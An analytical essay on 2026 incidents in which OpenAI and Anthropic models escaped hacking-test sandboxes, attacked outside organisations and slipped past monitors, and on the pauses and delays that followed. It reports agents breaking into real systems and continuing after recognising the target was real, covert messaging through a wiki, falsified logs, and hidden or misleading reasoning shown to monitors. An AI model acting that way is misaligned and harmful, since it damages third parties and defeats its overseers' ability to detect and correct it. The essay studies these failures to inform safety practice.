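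Dickens's prediction about what companies will do is more convincing than the conclusion that the outcome must be bad. A company that never raises the share of its resources spent on safety is assuming that AI will make safety research easier at least as fast as safety gets harder. Nobody has good evidence on whether this is true, and the company will find out during crunch time.

A company might justify not promising safety research a share of its computing power now by saying it doesn't know which research will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also sped up capabilities. Where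 full speed meant a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety, with most of the effort early, cut the chance to 51%. Cutting capability research as well lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results assume a regulator who enforces the rule, which OpenAI's Superalignment team did not have.

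## AI test break-outs in 2026 and the safeguards that were switched off

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic already had safeguards running on the products they sold, but they hadn't extended all of them to their own tests of how well their models can hack. They had less of an excuse than a company that spends little on safety research, which can say that nobody knows which research will work.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

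### Which safeguards were missing

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. Together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, it describes four safeguards that might have made a difference:

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it | In the July test | What OpenAI said it would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block help with hacking | Public products | Off | Flagged the models' answers as unsafe |
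| Standing instructions to the model, and the software around it | Public products | Simpler versions | Cut attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of their rate |
| "Auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen | Its coding agent, Codex | Off | Flagged most of the dangerous actions |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions | Many large training runs and most internal coding | Not running | Alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

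The result for filters means little, because a filter against hacking would have stopped the hacking test whether the target was a practice one or a real one. The figures for instructions and auto-review are more useful, but they come from preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the incident. The claim about monitors concerns the version in use in late August. By then OpenAI had used what it learned from the break-in to improve their detection of such behaviour, so the July version might have missed some of it.

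Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the Claude models had their usual safety training, but that Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that guard its public models against misuse. Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked what the models did, but gave no figures.

Both companies wanted to know what their models could do without filters. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for this reason. That explains the missing filters but not the missing monitors, because a monitor that only watches and alerts someone doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitors on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced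 training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The hacking test went unmonitored because it was a lower priority, not because anyone had decided it would be better without a monitor.

### Two different faults in the isolation

With the filters off, the safety of these tests depended on keeping the models away from the internet.

OpenAI had built and tested a system to contain its models, but they broke through it by finding previously unknown flaws in the software. The system therefore needed several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw would not be enough for a model to escape.

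Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Anthropic's testing partner, a security company called Irregular, had set up machines with live internet access, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Checking the connections before the tests began could have revealed the fault.

The same setup affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, and that Irregular had told it about the attack on July 29. Two competing developers had relied on Irregular to keep their tests offline.

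Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models mostly believed that their targets were part of the exercise. That argument is fair up to a point, but one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

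The incidents were also very rare. They involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic's staff had read a random 1% of the runs, their chance of picking at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

People would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of catching an incident. Spot checks are impractical at that rate, so a developer needs automated monitors on every run. Without them, the earliest incidents, in April, went unnoticed until July 24. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

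### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were exchanging messages and using the internet, both without permission | An internal team noticed, but the significance was lost on the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
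| June 27 | An alert showed that something was scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of a shared service, which had gone down | Responders rebuilt the service and closed the holes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |

By July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI hasn't explained the advice of June 27. In July, the responders treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software. They fixed the fault, and the tests resumed with agents that still had the same habits. Some of those agents had been in training while the unauthorised messages and internet access were available, so they could have learned to use them. According to Bergal, MIRI's researchers expected this kind of symptom-patching.

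The responders who traced the June alert had also seen that agents were leaving each other messages. So at least two groups inside OpenAI knew about the messages before July 5, but the leaders in charge that day didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI later said it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

An alert on July 19 finally stopped the tests, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had found the intruders itself and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security tools evidently protected OpenAI better than they protected outsiders, as one would expect from a developer that pays for safety out of self-interest.

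OpenAI probably had another warning. In May, its agents had also used a German wiki to communicate. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found about 15,000 of the agents' edits by searching the web. OpenAI had known about the activity but had not disclosed it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company knew before the Hugging Face break-in, partly because computers at OpenAI had visited the wiki just before the edits stopped. That evidence is circumstantial, but if the argument is right, OpenAI had seen its agents misuse an outside website weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

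OpenAI probably had time to require reasoning monitors before the attack. Its internal team noticed the agents' behaviour around May 26, and the attack began 46 days after that date. On July 20, OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, and 29 days later it announced that it now required reasoning monitors on all tests of this kind. Had it started on May 26 and taken as long, it would have finished about 17 days before the attack.

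That comparison slightly overstates the critics' case. In July the whole company was working on the problem and had stopped much of its research, which would have been hard to justify in May. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 staff had an alert and let the test continue, though stopping it would have taken no lead time.

### What the companies built afterwards

Both companies acted quickly once they knew about the break-ins. Their own accounts separate finished work from plans fairly clearly, although the "Changes made" section of OpenAI's technical report includes some tools the company was still "developing".

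| | Reported as done | Under way or planned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitoring | August 18: compulsory when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | August 26: extension to all work in which a model has tools |
| OpenAI: isolation | From July 20: much less internet access, and none to the service the agents had taken over; by August 18: a rule requiring stricter sandboxes | August 18: moving many paused projects to the new sandboxes |
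| OpenAI: stopping a run | August 18: after a top-level alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | August 26: tools to stop tests across the company, and automatic shutdown |
| OpenAI: staff | By August 26: some moved to security, safety and alignment | Clearer rules on who can stop a run |
| OpenAI: outside help | Advice from the security firm CrowdStrike; an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published on August 26 | August 4: a review of how it works with outside testers |
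| Anthropic | July 23: all hacking tests stopped and a search of past runs begun | July 30: continuous monitoring of tests, stricter checks on contractors and a review by METR |

In a later post, Anthropic described some changes it had made to its alignment and security work over the previous month.

Neither company said in its account what all this cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total and didn't say how many people it had moved. Its one firm figure, the 20% overhead for monitoring, is a share of the computing used by the monitored models, not of all OpenAI's computing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's August accounts don't mention such a grant.

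The outside investigation was useful but narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They focused on July 7 to 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the planned repairs, so they could not tell the public why OpenAI had missed the warnings or whether its repairs would work.

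In about 7% of the runs they examined, agents had falsified parts of their own records, though only on a small scale. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had changed the logs that its monitors read. Monitoring still calls for caution, because it depends on those logs being accurate, and agents that believed someone would check their records had already put a lot of work into altering them.

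### The escape in September

On September 20, soon after OpenAI's repairs, a model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot on the internet while working on an ordinary search task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already acknowledged dozens of other incidents, but that this was the first after July 20. OpenAI admitted a gap in its network controls and again paused training on its most advanced models.

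The new monitoring worked well at first. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), it raised a top-level alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, and a person began checking three minutes later. In July, the alert that stopped the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

Under the August rule, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, so the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the agent's first success, but it continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown failed, and for a while staff were unsure whether the run had stopped. OpenAI also discovered that a separate monitor for suspicious network traffic had excluded this training environment, and that some earlier attempts to get out had not set off a serious enough alarm.

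Within a month of the August announcements, an existing OpenAI safeguard was again missing where it was needed. This time other safeguards caught the problem, and the known harm was slight. There may have been another lapse. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered requests for comment.

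OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes a more thorough repair. The company built fully offline environments and had its strongest models attack them before it resumed training. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such holes in a deliberate attack is much better than finding them after a break-in, but their number suggests that the August version was far from finished.

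### The case for testing without safeguards

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, criticised the companies at a briefing in Washington on September 29. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one. Chan also said that the safety tests companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. If he is right, a good test result for a public product is weak evidence of how the same model behaves when used internally.

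The companies have a reasonable defence for switching the safeguards off. They test a model partly to decide which safeguards it will need, and a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. Anyone who gets round the filters or steals the model can use its full abilities, so the developer needs to know what those are before release. Anthropic accepted that such testing is safe only if the containment works.

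The defence applies to filters but not to monitoring, which a tester can keep on while the filters are off. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in the same month. On July 25 it began a hacking test with the filters off and internet access deliberately on. Models from OpenAI and another company exceeded the test's limits 19 times, twice in incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 28 the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and OpenAI reports that staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. The monitoring didn't prevent the 19 incidents, but it allowed staff to stop them within days, while Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

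Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable", an objection that applies to the repairs as well. METR says much the same about the AI agents that helped with its analysis. Developers have no real alternative to such tools, because people can't read tens of thousands of long transcripts, but unreliable tools will miss some of the behavior they are meant to find.

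### Fast investment or a late response

The companies' responses give considerable support to the view that developers will act in time. OpenAI could extend its monitors in a month because it had built them before the accident. It accepted real delays to its research. It had also paused internal use of another model to build new safeguards, a decision Mowshowitz approves of in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found all three incidents by the next day, so one company's accident quickly led another to check its own work, as people who think warning signs raise spending on safety would expect.

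The dates fit better with a less flattering account, in which public embarrassment prompted the companies to act. Every safeguard in the first table existed before July. OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules in May and June, but these private warnings led to very little change. The company extended its monitoring only after its models had harmed another company and it had to disclose this publicly. Anthropic could have searched its records at any time from April onwards, but did so only after a rival had been embarrassed.

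OpenAI's staff may have been less careless than they look in hindsight. Only the failure became public, so nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts they received that spring or how many they handled well. Even so, a forecast should give more weight to what triggered the spending than to how quickly it followed. The companies had invented and built the safeguards early but waited for an accident before using them everywhere. That delay wasn't catastrophic because everyone survived the accident.

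### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in early September and promised to have a framework within weeks for disclosing such events. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting some incidents but not this kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

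The Commission has since taken an interest in the break-outs themselves. The Next Web, citing Euronews, wrote that by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act applies to such tests. If they are right, the Act, like the companies' safeguards in July, covers the products that customers use but not the tests in which the models did the damage.

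## Delays to let AI safeguards catch up

A company whose safeguards lag behind its AI models can hold the models back until the safeguards are ready. In most of the models of AI races, developers resist such delays because rivals could overtake them in the meantime. But OpenAI and Anthropic accepted several delays in 2026, which makes that year the most direct test so far of whether companies in a race will give up time for safety.

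### What the companies held back

In April Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos. The model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Restricting such a model gives software makers a chance to fix the flaws before attackers can use it to find them, but it doesn't slow the training of the next model.

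OpenAI's two pauses went further because they stopped training. The first came in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted gradually, and on August 18, four weeks later, it was still moving many paused projects to stricter sandboxes.

On September 25, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to the model that had got round OpenAI's safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI set no date for restarting, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again in future. During the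 pause, it mainly built the offline training environments it described in October.

The pauses didn't apply to products already on sale. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause at such a time may cost less than it seems, if the company can use some of the chips idled by the pause to serve customers.

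Anthropic's largest steps were three that Amodei announced together on November 30, all described in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). One affects pretraining, the first long stage of training a new model.

| Step | Length | Purpose | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | Other research, with the help of existing models |
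| No general release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Better filters | Sales of current models, internal use of new ones |
| A wait after training each model that advances the frontier | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI | Any use except research to make future models more capable |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they come from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and inference (running finished models). A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 11.5 person-years of labour, which Anthropic gives up in capabilities work. The staff move is probably a better sign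 of Anthropic's intentions than the delay, since it is hard to reassign senior researchers just for show.

Anthropic delayed because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei writes that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. That makes the delay a better example of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, although Anthropic had plenty of warning. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems that spring and summer, and on November 10 it had declared its threshold for automated AI research met. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

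Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company lets them publish what they see.

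### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the later start will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because the research doesn't stop. While the training run waits, Anthropic's staff keep looking for better methods, and its current models keep helping them. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research six weeks late. Suppose that it would make research 6% faster than the model it replaces. Then the delay costs

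42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress. This is a much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows what the answer depends on. If the new model made research 25% faster, the cost would be about ten days.

A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every model. Amodei wants a law under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project estimated the median effects of that rule and of Anthropic's 14-day version:

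| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Each model has to wait before it can help build the next one, so the lost time adds up. These figures are very uncertain and assume that companies keep to the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, though Amodei says the wait may grow longer.

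AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Anthropic's six-week delay achieves very little by that standard. It gives Anthropic only two or three extra days to prepare safeguards that it will need whenever AI reaches a dangerous level, such as a way of checking research done by AI. But one purpose of the delay was to protect the next model's weights before that model exists, and Anthropic gets the full six weeks for that work.

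Six weeks is also short compared with the lead time of most safeguards. OpenAI took 29 days to require that all tests like the one in July use monitors it had already built. Anthropic needed at least seven months for the filters it switched on in 2025. By January, Anthropic can probably finish repairs that are under way, but not build a new kind of protection. It has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

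The 14-day wait may also be useful because it gives Anthropic at least two weeks of early crunch time to test a dangerous model before using it for capabilities research. In 2025, the company's testers needed almost a week to decide whether one model could help people make biological weapons, so two weeks is enough for some important tests but leaves little time to fix any problems they find.

### Slowing down without stopping

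In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He argued that more spending on safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

In November Amodei ruled out stopping, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. In June the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. The two positions are compatible if the pause is meant for an emergency, but Amodei does not think the present situation calls for a pause.

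Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, explained with rough numbers why stopping alone could be a bad bet. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%.

If Anthropic drops out, the chance that AI goes well falls to 60%. But a delay that cuts Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40% is still worthwhile if it raises the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80% to more than 85%. If the delay lowers the chance of being first by only one percentage point, the chance that Anthropic's AI goes well needs to rise by about 0.4 percentage points.

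The usual objection to delay, that it helps less careful rivals, is therefore weak when the delay sets a company back by only a few days of progress. For the same reason, Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of whether it would accept a larger setback. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic actually fell six weeks behind, it would lose 12% to 23% of such a lead over China, but if the AI Futures Project is right, it will lose about 1%.

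Dearnaley's argument also requires Anthropic to be the more careful developer. Every company in the race can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, even if its "Race to the Top" also encourages them to adopt better safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify encouraging the race.

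The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its researchers don't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. They think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The United States can't take that long by itself without losing its lead, so it would probably need an agreement with China. The researchers recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China's government were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

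This plan depends on China responding to a pause by negotiating rather than catching up, which nobody has tested. Amodei's plan requires solving the main safety problems within a lead of six to 12 months. He presents no evidence that this is possible, only his belief that good choices can make the risks very small.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei would block companies from training or using models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would slow the work that continues during Anthropic's delay, and regulators could measure computing power more easily than judge whether a model is safe enough. Both want the government to be able to block the use of dangerous models inside companies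 as well as in products.

### How other companies responded

Leaders and staff at several companies had called for a slower pace before Amodei's first essay. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the petition's wording. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals.

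*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply to Amodei's September essay, in which he agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI was quick to copy this practice, but it requires a company to give up much less than a delay would.

Agreement on speed has been harder to reach. In October Altman presented to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.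 They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their limits would mostly apply later.

A day before Anthropic announced its steps, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models, Constantin reports. At least one large rival was therefore using the process that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow. President Trump had also told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there.

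Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and the company could afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion. Still, the rise counts against the claim that investors would always punish a delay.

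### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, or perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

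The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But the companies don't dispute the fears in the replies that Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

The sources also said that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing, sometimes by getting round safety features. The most advanced models have hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people checking. Since August OpenAI has relied heavily on monitors that read models' written reasoning. If the sources are right, those monitors will become less reliable as the models improve, so a company that uses a delay only to install more of them may gain little.

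Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing the models but leave most other dangers in place. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and did so during a test. Thieves could still steal an internal model's weights. The model could also do the most harm inside the company, where it may have access to the code, the computing clusters and the training of its successor. The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

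Anthropic's steps address some risks of internal use better than others. The hold on general release is meant to last until the misuse filters improve, but those filters do little about a model that causes harm on its own. The 14-day wait applies only to research that makes future models more capable, so Anthropic could use a new model for other internal work immediately. Isolation and monitoring therefore have to be ready when training begins, long before any decision about release. Customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model they never use, so the longer a company keeps its best models internal, the more it will depend on the outside evaluators it gives access to.
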